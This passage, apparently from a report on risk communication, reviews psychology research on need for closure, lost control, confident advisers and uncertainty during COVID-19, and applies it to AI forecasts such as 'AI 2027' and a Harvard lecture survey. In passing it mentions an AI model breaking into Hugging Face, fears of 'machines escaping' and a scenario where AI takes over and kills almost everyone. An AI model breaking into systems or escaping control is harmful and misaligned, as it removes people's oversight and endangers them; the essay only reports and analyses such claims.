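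These effects are fragile. The 0.39 missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.08). The difference in effect between the two crashes depended partly on excluding two outliers, and it accounted for only about 1% of the variation in belief. Marchlewska and colleagues also measured need for closure without manipulating it, so a related trait, such as prejudice, may explain some of the result. The crash itself mattered more. Average belief in a conspiracy was 2.80 for the unexplained crash and 2.15 for the explained one, a gap of about half a standard deviation. Some of that gap is reasonable, because a secret plot is more plausible when nobody knows what happened.

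Other research also suggests that the wish for certainty has a modest influence. *Reasons to believe* (Cichocka and others) combined 279 studies of conspiracy belief, covering 137,406 participants. Conspiracy belief had a correlation of 0.14 with epistemic motives, which include the wish for certainty, so these motives account for about 2% of the differences in conspiracy belief between people.

If the plane-crash result carries over to AI, the quality of the first official explanation matters a lot. When a developer can explain what its models did and why, people who want closure will tend to accept that explanation and resist others, even if it later proves wrong. They will tend to accept whichever explanation they come across if nobody can explain the incident, and that may be "the company staged it" as easily as "the machines are escaping".

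Sheveland expected people with a high need for closure to prefer all-purpose authorities, whom they consult about many subjects, to specialists, because one such source can settle many questions. Her seven studies gave mixed results. People with a high need did have fewer authorities, and in one pilot study they listed more all-purpose ones. But when she asked whom they relied on, they leaned more on specialists. This held both for people whose need was always high and for people whose need she had raised by asking them to recall their own past behaviour. The finding fits Albertson and Gadarian's argument that anxious citizens turn to experts better than it fits the idea that frightened people abandon experts for pundits. It does not show whether the same people would stay with an expert who declined to give a definite answer.

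#### When other people disagree

Public argument after a shock brings another kind of threat, because people hear others contradict what they believe. Olcaysoy Okten, Kiselev and Oettingen (2024), in *Misplaced certainty and simple thinking*, asked 647 Americans to name a policy that would improve society. Some had to choose one they were certain about and others one they had doubts about. They then imagined a world in which most people said they were right, or most said they were wrong, and rated how far they would think in black-and-white terms there, for example by seeing everyone as a friend or an enemy. The averages, on a seven-point scale, were:

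| | Most people agree | Most people disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Certain about the policy | 2.55 | 3.51 |
| Doubtful about the policy | 2.48 | 3.23 |

Olcaysoy Okten and colleagues emphasise that people showed the most black-and-white thinking when they were certain and others disagreed with them. But disagreement had a much larger effect than certainty. It raised scores for such thinking by 0.96 points among people who were certain and 0.75 among people who had doubts, while certainty raised them by only 0.07 when others agreed and 0.28 when they disagreed. In a similar experiment with 468 people, in which the majority called the belief unknowable instead of wrong, certain and doubtful people scored almost the same (3.43 and 3.36).

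The participants only imagined these worlds, and sorting people into friends and enemies may be fairly accurate in a world where nearly everyone opposes you. Still, the result is a problem for anyone who answers an alarming claim about AI with "nobody can know that", because the 468 participants had to imagine this kind of contradiction. The researchers also found no general preference for simplicity. When 291 people rated two texts for a work presentation, the detailed one averaged 5.77 out of 7 and the simple one 3.60.

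### The lost-control experiments

According to compensatory control theory, people who feel they have lost control of their lives look for order elsewhere, for instance in a strong government, a controlling God or a hidden pattern behind events. Most people can do nothing about what AI laboratories build, so if the theory is right, an incident that makes them feel helpless should make claims with a clear culprit or a fixed date more appealing to them.

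The best-known evidence is Whitson and Galinsky's *Lacking Control Increases Illusory Pattern Perception* (2008), which reports six experiments. In one, participants tried to work out a rule while receiving random feedback, so nothing they did helped. They then scored 44.9 on a questionnaire about wanting structure, compared with 38.2 for people who had received no feedback. In another, 25 participants recalled a threatening situation, which some had controlled and others had not. Those who had lacked control saw more images in patterns of random dots (2.92 against 0.92) and rated a conspiracy as more likely (4.42 against 3.50). The two groups' memories were about equally threatening, so Whitson and Galinsky concluded that the cause was the loss of control and not the threat.

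They admitted that their samples were small, but argued that this made the results more convincing, since only a large effect can reach significance in a small sample. The argument has a flaw. Researchers often express an effect as d, the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation. With about 12 people in each group, a result reaches significance only if

d > 2.07 × √(1/12 + 1/13) ≈ 0.83

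If the true effect is 0.2, most experiments of this size will find no significant effect, and many of those will go unpublished. An experiment will reach significance only if chance makes the effect look at least four times its real size. A set of small experiments with significant results may therefore reflect either a large effect or a small one combined with selective publication.

Later work suggests that losing control has a small effect on such beliefs or none. Van Elk and Lodder, in *Experimental manipulations of control do not increase illusory pattern perception* (2018), ran seven experiments on magical thinking, conspiracy beliefs, paranormal beliefs and the tendency to detect other agents. They found no effect of lost control, and their statistical analysis supported the hypothesis that there was none. They also repeated an earlier meta-analysis and found a relatively small effect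 and strong signs of publication bias. Stojanov and Halberstadt, in *Does lack of control lead to conspiracy beliefs?* (2020), combined published and unpublished studies and got d = −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Their six online studies with Jesse Bering, reported in *Does Perceived Lack of Control Lead to Conspiracy Theory Beliefs?* (2020), also cast doubt on the link.

Van Elk and Lodder suspect that recalling an old experience may not make people feel out of control. A real disaster surely does, and the evidence from real events is more favourable. Stojanov, Bering and Halberstadt (2022), in *Perceived Lack of Control and Conspiracy Theory Beliefs*, found that people on the losing side of a referendum came to believe more in conspiracies, as did tornado victims in conspiracies about the weather. The more a victim's sense of control had changed, the more that belief changed.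 Neither event was randomly assigned, though, and losing a vote gives people other reasons for suspicion.

#### Reminders of death

Terror management theory, a related idea, holds that thoughts of death make people cling to the beliefs that give their lives meaning. Its experiments are useful for the question about AI because the threat usually has little to do with the belief. In Nail, McGregor and colleagues' *Threat causes liberals to think like conservatives* (2009), 58 students in Canada wrote about either their own death or watching television and then stated how sure they were of their opinions on abortion and capital punishment. After writing about death, students who cared little for consistency and predictability became about as sure as those who cared a lot. They had learned nothing about either issue, so if the effect is real, fear alone made them more certain.

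Kossowska and colleagues describe another experiment in which thoughts of death strengthened belief in God among believers and atheism among atheists. If the confidence view is right, threat should likewise make people who already fear an AI catastrophe more convinced of it, and people who dismiss the risk more dismissive.

Attempts to repeat this kind of experiment have gone badly. In 2019 a project called Many Labs 4 published results from 21 laboratories that had repeated a classic death-reminder study with more than 2,000 participants in total. They found almost no effect, even in laboratories that had consulted the original researchers. Supporters of the theory objected that the project hadn't followed its own plan for excluding small samples. The dispute concerns one experiment among hundreds, but until it is resolved, a result from 58 students is weak evidence.

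### A lasting trait or a passing state

A lasting trait can't cause public opinion to change within a week, since the population has the same traits before and after. Traits can only help to explain which people changed. For a shock to make the public as a whole favour certainty, it has to induce a temporary state in which people want more certainty.

There is reasonable evidence for need for closure as a trait, since people's scores correlate with how they judge unexplained events, though the effects are small. It also exists as a temporary state. Noise, deadlines and tiredness reliably bring it on, and Sheveland reports that people in this state behaved much like people with the trait. The evidence that fear brings on the state is weaker. It comes mainly from Orehek and colleagues' experiments with reminders of terrorism, with indirect support from the Paris study, and related experiments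 on lost control and death have replicated poorly.

A crisis may therefore increase the need for closure more through deadlines and exhaustion than through fear. If so, the effect would be much stronger on a minister who has to decide by morning whether to shut down an AI service than on someone reading about the incident on a phone. But the minister will also have to account for the decision, which reduces the need for closure.

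### An experiment on AI claims

To separate fear from learning, researchers could assign people at random to one of four groups:

| | Article about AI that reveals nothing about its dangers | Plain account of a real AI incident |
|---|---|---|
| **Calm film** | neither fear nor evidence | evidence only |
| **Frightening film about something else** | fear only | both |

The frightening film might show a flood. It should not involve technology or experts' mistakes, because either could give people good reason to change their views on AI. The account of the incident should be as dull as possible, so that it informs people without alarming them much.

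All participants would then rate how believable they found three claims about the same outcome and deadline, attributed to equally qualified speakers: "AI will cause a catastrophe by 2036", "There is about a 10% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2036" and "AI will not cause a catastrophe by 2036". The study should include the denial because a person who wants closure could accept either certain answer. Participants should see the claims together, as they would in a public debate.

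The figure of interest is how much more the film raises belief in a certain claim than in the calibrated one:

effect of fear = (certain − calibrated, after the frightening film) − (certain − calibrated, after the calm film)

Suppose that after the calm film people rate the claim of certain catastrophe at 40 out of 100 and the 10% claim at 55, a difference of −15. After the frightening film the ratings are 52 and 57, a difference of −5. Fear has raised both ratings, but it has raised the rating of the certain claim by 10 points more. Among people who read the uninformative article, learning about AI can't explain this.

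The confidence view predicts an effect like this for the claim of catastrophe, for the denial, or for both. The transparency view predicts roughly no effect, or a gain for the 10% claim. The events view predicts that the film will have little effect, and that the account of the incident will raise belief in both warnings and lower belief in the denial. To see whether people overreact to the incident, the researchers could ask them beforehand how likely they think a catastrophe is, and how much more likely such an incident would be if the danger were real than if it were not. Bayes' rule then gives the probability each person should reach based on those answers, and the researchers can compare it with the one the person reports afterwards.

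Researchers would need about 16 ÷ 0.2² = 400 people in each group they compare, or 1,600 for all four, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.2. Participants should fill in the closure questionnaire at least a week before the experiment, to measure the trait, and answer a few questions about their wish for a definite answer just after the film, to measure the state. If the film makes certain claims more believable without increasing that wish, then fear affects belief through something other than need for closure.

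Researchers could also use the same participants to test whether people freeze on the answers they reach while afraid. A week later, the researchers would give everyone who had read about the incident a new report with an ordinary explanation for it, such as a badly configured test, and ask for their ratings again. If freezing occurs, those who saw the frightening film should change their ratings less than those who saw the calm one.

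## Whether confident forecasters are rewarded

Confident forecasters may benefit from a crisis even if fear has no effect on what people want to hear, because people tend to judge a forecast by what happened next. Suppose an event has a true chance of 60%, and Gita puts it at 90% while Hugo puts it at 60%. Gita's number is closer to the outcome whenever the event happens, so she looks like the better forecaster six times in ten, even though Hugo had the chance exactly right.

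Researchers often score forecasts by squared error. They count an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, subtract the stated probability and square the result, so a lower score is better. On average, the two can expect:

Gita: 0.6 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.006 + 0.324 = 0.33

Hugo: 0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.096 + 0.144 = 0.24

Gita does worse because her misses add so much to her error. More generally, if an event has a true chance of p, someone who says q can expect an error of p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term is the same for every forecaster, and the second is zero only when q equals p. So a forecaster who wants a good average score should state the probability they believe.

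It takes a fairly long record for this to show. Gita gains 0.15 on Hugo each time the event happens and loses 0.45 each time it doesn't, so she comes out ahead only if more than three-quarters of the events happen. If every event has a 60% chance and none affects the others, her prospects are:

| Number of events | Chance that Gita has the better total score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 34% |
| 10 | 17% |
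| 20 | 5% |

A crisis helps Gita even more than the first row suggests, because people go back to old forecasts after a shock has happened. After the Hugging Face break-in, anyone who had called such an incident nearly certain looked better than anyone who had called it more likely than not. People don't compare forecasts on days when no AI model breaks into anything, so they see Gita's successes but not her failures.

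Competition makes this worse. Suppose a television producer invites back whichever forecaster was closest, and a third forecaster, Ines, says 75%. If the event happens, Gita was closest, and if it doesn't, Hugo was. Ines is never invited back, although her expected error of about 0.26 is much smaller than Gita's. She would have a better chance if she said 95% or 40%. Kenneth Lichtendahl and Robert Winkler reached a similar conclusion in 2007 using a game-theory model, which the investment writer LeCompte summarises. Forecasters who are rewarded for beating each other have good reason to state extreme probabilities, so a pundit who sounds certain may privately be less sure.

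### Advisers who sound sure

Gita may also have an advantage before anyone knows the outcome. Paul Price and Eric Stone coined the term "confidence heuristic" for the habit of taking a speaker's confidence as a sign of knowledge. Their *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004) reports three experiments in which college students evaluated two fictional financial advisers. Each adviser gave the chance that various stocks would rise. Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001) puts the number of stocks at 24. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. Both correctly predicted the direction of the same number of stocks, so they differed only in how sure they sounded.

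Two-thirds of the students said they would rather hire the overconfident adviser. They also tended to think this adviser knew more, and in the third experiment the advisers' confidence affected how many correct calls the students believed each had made. Publishing track records may therefore not settle which forecasters deserve trust, since people may misread a record in favour of the more confident speaker.

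The third experiment also suggested that people who scored high on right-wing authoritarianism or on need for cognition, the enjoyment of hard thinking, liked the overconfident adviser more than others did. A survey of Dutch adults linked right-wing authoritarianism to the need for closure. The finding about need for cognition is hard to reconcile with the view that the confidence heuristic is a shortcut for lazy people.

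In *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, Radzevick and Moore ran experiments in which advisers sold advice to customers. Advisers competed for customers in one experiment, and each had a single customer in another. They were overconfident in both, and their overconfidence helped them sell their advice, but they were more overconfident when they had competitors. In a third study, competition had this effect even when some advisers were better than others.

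At a conference in 2009, Don Moore described an experimental market for advice, according to a *New Scientist* report reproduced in Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*. Volunteers won cash for guessing people's weights from photographs, and in each of eight rounds they bought advice from one of four other volunteers. They could see how confident each adviser was, but not the weight the adviser had guessed. More confident advisers attracted more buyers from the start, and advisers gave increasingly precise answers as the game went on. This trend disappeared when buyers could only take or leave a single adviser. Buyers did start to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but their preference for confidence was stronger.

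Moore added that following the most confident person often makes sense, because people tend to give more precise answers about subjects they know well. That approach fails when speakers have an incentive to exaggerate, as they do after an AI shock, when dozens of commentators compete for a few interviews. An official with one scientific adviser is more like the buyer who can only take the advice or leave it.

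The economists Ben Smith and Jadrian Wooten studied pundits who predicted sports games on Twitter and counted the followers each one gained. According to Isegoria's *When Confidence Trumps Competence*, accuracy brought a small but statistically significant increase in followers, and confidence was nearly three times as powerful, even though sports fans learn within hours whether a prediction was right. But people may follow a confident pundit for fun without trusting his predictions.

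Tetlock found something similar among professional experts. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he scored tens of thousands of forecasts by 284 experts over about two decades. The experts most in demand with the media were more overconfident than their less prominent colleagues. This could be because producers choose overconfident guests, as Tetlock has argued, or because fame makes people overconfident. Either way, the views the public hears most are a poor sample of expert opinion.

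### When the confident adviser turns out to be wrong

Confident people can also lose more credibility than unconfident ones when they turn out to be wrong. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), Elizabeth Tenney and her colleagues had participants judge two witnesses to a car accident, one confident and one not. As The Psychologist describes it, participants at first found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had made a mistake about what they had been doing earlier that day, they found the unconfident one more credible.

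This is a sensible way to judge people. If a witness is certain about her morning and gets it wrong, we have reason to doubt what she says about the accident too, whereas a hesitant witness who gets something wrong was right to hesitate. In two later experiments, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney asked participants to choose between opposing witnesses and found that neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained the choice. People assume that a speaker's confidence is justified until they see evidence of whether it is, and then they go by the evidence.

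*Confidence as an Expression of Commitment* (Vullioud et al., 2017) compares a confident statement to a promise, because the speaker stakes their reputation on it. This gives listeners a reason to believe confident speakers and a reason to punish them if they are wrong. In four experiments, participants received the same advice from a confident person and an unconfident one, followed it, and then learned that it was bad. The confident adviser lost more trust, but the loss was smaller when participants had accepted the advice for some reason other than the adviser's confidence. An AI researcher who explains the evidence for a warning may therefore lose less trust over a mistake than one who asks people to take the warning on trust.

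In these experiments, the researchers told participants that the advice or testimony was wrong, but outside the laboratory somebody has to discover the error. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, therefore varied how easy it was to check the advice. In their first study, 184 people, mostly students, estimated strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs. They assigned probabilities to 14 ten-pound bands, heard from an adviser who had supposedly seen a full-body picture, and could then revise their estimates. They earned lottery tickets under a version of the squared-error rule, which rewarded them for reporting their beliefs honestly.

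Each participant had one of four fictional advisers. The adviser's confidence averaged either 95% or 30%, and the advice on the first five photographs was either all correct or all wrong. Participants learned the true weight after each of these five. They later rated the adviser's credibility, with these average scores:

| | Adviser was right | Adviser was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Confident adviser** | 4.00 | 2.23 |
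| **Unsure adviser** | 3.67 | 2.84 |

Accurate advisers gained 0.33 points by being confident, while inaccurate ones lost 0.61. Confidence did not significantly affect how far participants moved their estimates towards the adviser's, which depended on the adviser's accuracy.

The second study had 377 participants in three groups. After each photograph, the first group learned for free how accurate the adviser had been, and the results were much as before. The second group never found out, so the accuracy of the advice made no difference to their responses. They rated confident advisers as more credible (3.54 against 3.20) and moved 93% of the way to a confident adviser's figure, compared with 60% for an unsure adviser's.

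People in the third group could spend one lottery ticket per photograph on a check, when the most they could win on a photograph was two. They did so about 22% of the time. Of those with an unsure adviser, 53% checked at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident adviser. Confidence thus discouraged checks that might have shown it was unwarranted. People in this group moved 77% of the way to a confident adviser's figure and 54% of the way to an unsure one's, yet they did not rate the confident advisers as significantly more credible. A poll that asks people whether they trust a forecaster may therefore understate that forecaster's influence.

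The check was expensive, so the people who declined it may have been reasonable to do so. Checking a claim about AI often takes a lot of work too, because a reader has to find the original forecast, work out what it meant and learn whether some technical result satisfies it. Nobody can check warnings about the 2030s yet, so everyone is in the position of the second group.

Forecasters are better calibrated when someone else checks their predictions. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) followed thousands of people in a tournament that scored their predictions about world events over three years. The forecasters' confidence roughly matched their accuracy, with only slight overconfidence.

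#### Uncertain events and unsure advisers

Most of these experiments don't distinguish how likely an event is from how sure the forecaster is of that estimate. American intelligence analysts have to state the two separately. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons, 2018) distinguished them in 11 studies with 4,806 participants. People preferred advisers who sounded confident, but they did not rate advisers lower for giving ranges or numerical probabilities, or for calling one outcome more likely than another. When they had to choose between an adviser who gave certain advice and one who gave uncertain advice, they were more likely to choose the one who gave uncertain advice.

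This finding may be compatible with Price and Stone, whose calibrated adviser also gave numerical probabilities but lost to a more extreme one, because the studies made different comparisons. Price and Stone compared a moderate probability with an extreme one, while Gaertig and Simmons compared probabilities with flat predictions. An audience could prefer "90%" to both "it will happen" and "60%". If so, a researcher who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% is unlikely to lose the audience to a rival who says flatly that it will happen, but more likely to lose it to one who says 95%.

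### Cautious forecasts about AI

A forecaster can also be miscalibrated by being too cautious. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd compared 18 months of AI progress with various groups' predictions. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but Todd reckons that anyone who had read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done fairly well.

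Todd's own forecasts were bolder than most, and several were still too low:

| What they forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes with 80% reliability | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
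| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, a survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve an unsolved problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. The median answer was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had put the chance of such a breakthrough by the end of 2027 at 7%. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted it in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus had overconfidently dismissed his prediction as "pure fantasy".

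Another tally seems to show the opposite. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects the loudest public predictions about AI. Of the five it could settle by September, one was correct, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The four misses included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Geoffrey Hinton's that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021.

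Both tallies can be right. The ledger consists of high-profile predictions, which are probably bolder than most. Each is scored as a hit or a miss, so a prediction that comes true three months late counts as a miss, just like one that never comes true. Todd looks at how far off the forecasts were and in which direction. Someone who named a date for every breakthrough and was always a year early would score zero in the ledger, yet would have given a better picture of the past 18 months than most superforecasters did.

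Todd's evidence is weaker than the same number of independent questions would provide. The table of Gita's prospects assumed independent events, but scores in maths, scores in programming and the length of tasks AI can do all rise together when AI research speeds up. Todd gives this speed-up as the main reason for the early misses. In early 2025 it was unclear whether a faster trend that began in 2024 would continue, and many forecasts fell halfway between that trend and the older, slower one. A forecaster who was wrong about whether it would continue would therefore miss on nearly every measure. The record since then counts as perhaps two or three independent events, and Gita could easily be ahead by luck after so few.

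Underestimating AI's progress on benchmarks also doesn't show that someone underestimates its danger. Superforecasters who underestimated maths scores should raise their odds that AI will soon become very capable. But the chance that a very capable AI escapes control is a separate judgment, and nobody has scored forecasts of it yet.

### "AI 2027" and its changing dates

The forecasters at the AI Futures Project have published their changes of mind more openly than almost anyone. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors released *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. In one of its two endings, AI then kills almost everyone. The story is concrete, and readers could easily mistake its title for a firm prediction.

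Todd points out that the scenario represented the authors' mode, not their median. The mode is the single most likely year, and the median is the year by which the chance reaches 50%. Suppose a forecaster gives superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029, and spreads the rest over later years. The mode is 2027 and the median is 2029, so the forecaster could honestly write a story set in 2027 while giving 80% odds that superintelligence will not arrive that year.

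Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, critics who see AI as a "normal technology", had unexpected success with the essay that set out their view. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) called the essay the most influential thing either of them had done. They also compared their view with *AI 2027* and explained why it is hard to find a middle ground between the two. A journalist at Understanding AI who took part in a role-playing exercise run by Kokotajlo at a conference in Berkeley also described two camps, one that expected AI to transform everything soon and another that thought it practically useless.

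Then progress seemed to slow, and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, disappointed many people. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, wrote that there had been good arguments for expecting very fast progress that year. In practice, the length of software task that AI could handle had doubled about every 135 days, which was faster than the roughly 185 days of 2024 but not the leap some had expected. Other people drew a bigger conclusion and moved towards the "normal technology" view. Narayanan and Kapoor, unusually, turned down the credit, warning that anyone persuaded by disappointment with GPT-5 might not quite understand the thesis.

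The *AI 2027* authors also moved their dates back, and then forward again:

| Date of forecast | What they forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | The scenario has AI taking over AI research during 2027 |
| About the end of 2025 | Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" is late 2029 |
| April 2026 | The same median is mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029 |
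| November 2026 | All the authors expect a superhuman AI researcher, probably in 2027 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an automated coder as AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than give it up. The superhuman AI researcher is a later milestone, at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the best human researchers without AI. The table exaggerates how much later the forecasts moved in 2025, because its rows mix milestones and the first gives a mode while the next two give medians. A reader commenting on the update placed the forecasters' dates at that point between their original ones and the later ones from the end of 2025.

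In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecast dates had become slightly earlier. They also conceded a large weakness in their method, which relied on the length of tasks that AI can do. Nobody knew what task length would amount to an automated coder, and different assumptions about the trend in task length gave vastly different dates.

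In November, METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from these figures that AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold. Kokotajlo's version of their model, less than three months old, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. Lifland and colleagues admitted that the model had been wrong and looked for the cause. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

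Anyone who saw only the post's full title, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", got a more confident claim than the text makes. The text says that a superhuman AI researcher will "likely" arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, and warns that the modelling may contain errors. Cotra (2026) wrote about the same report four days earlier, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, and included a condition in the subtitle. It said that simple extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year "if acceleration compounds".

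Some readers who agreed with the change of direction thought it went too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, and worried that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it was only a possibility. Mowshowitz added that many of the revisions "feel like people fixing their failure to update previously".

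This complaint follows from a rule about calibrated beliefs. If someone expects that next month's news will probably raise their estimate, they should raise it now. A calibrated forecaster's estimate may change a lot, but the direction of its next change should be unpredictable. The *AI 2027* timelines meet this standard better than forecasts that moved earlier at every revision. They became longer when progress seemed slow and shorter when the evidence changed.

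Todd judged the original scenario to be one of the most accurate forecasts, with events moving 70% to 90% as fast as in the story. It underestimated revenue, projecting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Even so, a person who read the scenario in 2025 and took its title as a promise would have been disappointed by the end of that year and impressed a year later, though its authors' underlying view changed much less.

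### A confident book and its audience

The most direct evidence on how people respond to a very confident claim about AI comes from a lecture. The title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states its thesis. Soares spoke about it at Harvard for about 13 minutes on 11 March 2026. Greg Kestin, a physics teacher there, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions.

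Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, gave the audience the same anonymous survey before and after. It asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming that nobody outside the companies did much to stop them. Of about 180 people present, 89 answered both times. Their median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (54 of the 89) did not change their answer. The changes depended on how much people had already heard about the subject:

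| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The "experts" were self-described, and the 20% who lowered their estimates were two people. The groups had given similar estimates before the talk, so the differences appeared during the evening. Newcomers' confidence in their own estimates also rose the most, by 0.80 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.30 for the whole audience.

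Kestin and Soares think people were updating their beliefs, because those who changed their views also tended to become more confident. But people would become more confident whether the arguments or Soares's certainty had persuaded them. The difference between newcomers and experts also fits both explanations. Newcomers had good reason to change their views because they were hearing many of the arguments for the first time, while experts had already taken them into account. But newcomers were also the least able to check what Soares said, like the participants who could not find out whether their adviser was right.

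After an hour with a speaker who agrees with the book's thesis that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence, 35% of the audience still put the risk below 40%.

They were also an unusual audience. They had chosen to attend an event with that title, and before it began, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 poll of American voters, 70% agreed with the same statement, as did about 40% in a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates. In 2023, AI researchers gave a median answer of 5% to a similar question about the probability of extinction, which didn't assume that companies would proceed unimpeded. People who find the thesis absurd probably stayed at home, so the survey can't show whether such a confident claim would have persuaded them or put them off. Some who did come may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who co-wrote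 the survey.

The lecture was not a crisis, and its audience had no urgent decision to make. It shows how interested people respond to a confident claim when they have an hour to hear objections to it, which is much more consideration than most people gave the viral warning in September. Nobody has compared this with how a second audience responds to the same arguments from a speaker who puts the risk at 20%.

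## Stated uncertainty during COVID-19

During COVID-19, researchers showed similar audiences the same alarming figure, varied how much doubt they expressed about it, and asked people how much they trusted it.

### A range and a bare remark

Kerr and colleagues surveyed 10,519 people in 12 countries between March and May 2020. Everyone read that COVID-19 was usually mild, but that about 17% of infected people between 70 and 80 needed hospital treatment. One group read nothing more. Another saw "(range between 10% and 34%)" after the figure. A third read an extra sentence, which said that the percentage was uncertain and might be "somewhat higher or lower". People then rated the number, and the people responsible for producing it, on seven-point scales. The averages were:

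| | How uncertain the number seemed | Trust in the number | Trust in its source |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Figure alone** | 3.70 | 4.28 | 4.67 |
| **With a range** | 3.87 | 4.13 | 4.61 |
| **With a bare remark** | 4.08 | 4.02 | 4.55 |

The range slightly lowered trust in the number, but its effect on trust in the source was too small to distinguish from chance. The bare remark had larger but still small effects, lowering trust in the number by about a fifth of a standard deviation and trust in the source by less than a tenth.

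The range conveyed more uncertainty than the remark because it included a figure twice the estimate, while the wording of the remark was only "somewhat higher or lower". People lost less trust when they learned how large the uncertainty was, even though it was very large.

The pattern was much the same in most countries. South Koreans reacted worse to the range than others did. South Korea ranks high on an index of discomfort with uncertainty, but so do Japan and France, where reactions followed the usual pattern. All three versions said "about 17%", so the experiment compared degrees of admitted uncertainty and didn't test a calibrated message against one that expressed certainty.

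In a second study in May 2020, Kerr and colleagues gave 2,309 people in the UK either a current figure or a projection. Some read that about 555 people a day had died in the past week, with a range of 439 to 698. Others read that about 591 a day would die in the coming week, with a range of 371 to 1,081. Again, some people saw no range, and others saw the bare remark instead.

Trust in the number averaged 4.12 when people saw the figure alone, 4.23 with the range and 3.76 with the remark. The first two averages are statistically indistinguishable. None of the wordings changed trust in the source. People thought the projection was more uncertain than the current figure unless they had read the remark, but they trusted the two equally. The results therefore did not support the suggestion that audiences accept uncertainty about the future more readily than uncertainty about the present. The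 test was imperfect because the researchers used real figures and the range for the projection was much wider than the range for the current figure.

Admitting uncertainty did not raise trust in either study. Advocates of transparency are therefore right that speakers lose little trust by giving a range, but wrong if they expect candour to raise trust immediately.

The results also bear on whether threat makes people less patient with doubt. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* reports similar UK experiments that the same group ran before the pandemic, on subjects that included global warming and immigration. There, a bare remark that a number was uncertain lowered trust in it by about 0.55 standard deviations, compared with 0.19 and 0.25 in the two pandemic studies. If fear made people want certainty, the remark should have lowered trust more in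 spring 2020, but it seems to have lowered it less. The comparison is rough, since the subjects and samples differed and exposure to the pandemic was not randomized. Still, it is one of the few possible comparisons between calm and frightened audiences, and it goes against the confidence view.

### Why an American study found otherwise

Sarah Kreps and Doug Kriner, who study government at Cornell, ran five survey experiments on more than 6,000 Americans in May and June 2020. Participants trusted scientists less after seeing a forecast of deaths given as a range. According to Kerr and colleagues, Kreps and Kriner concluded that a range "comes at a cost of eroding public confidence".

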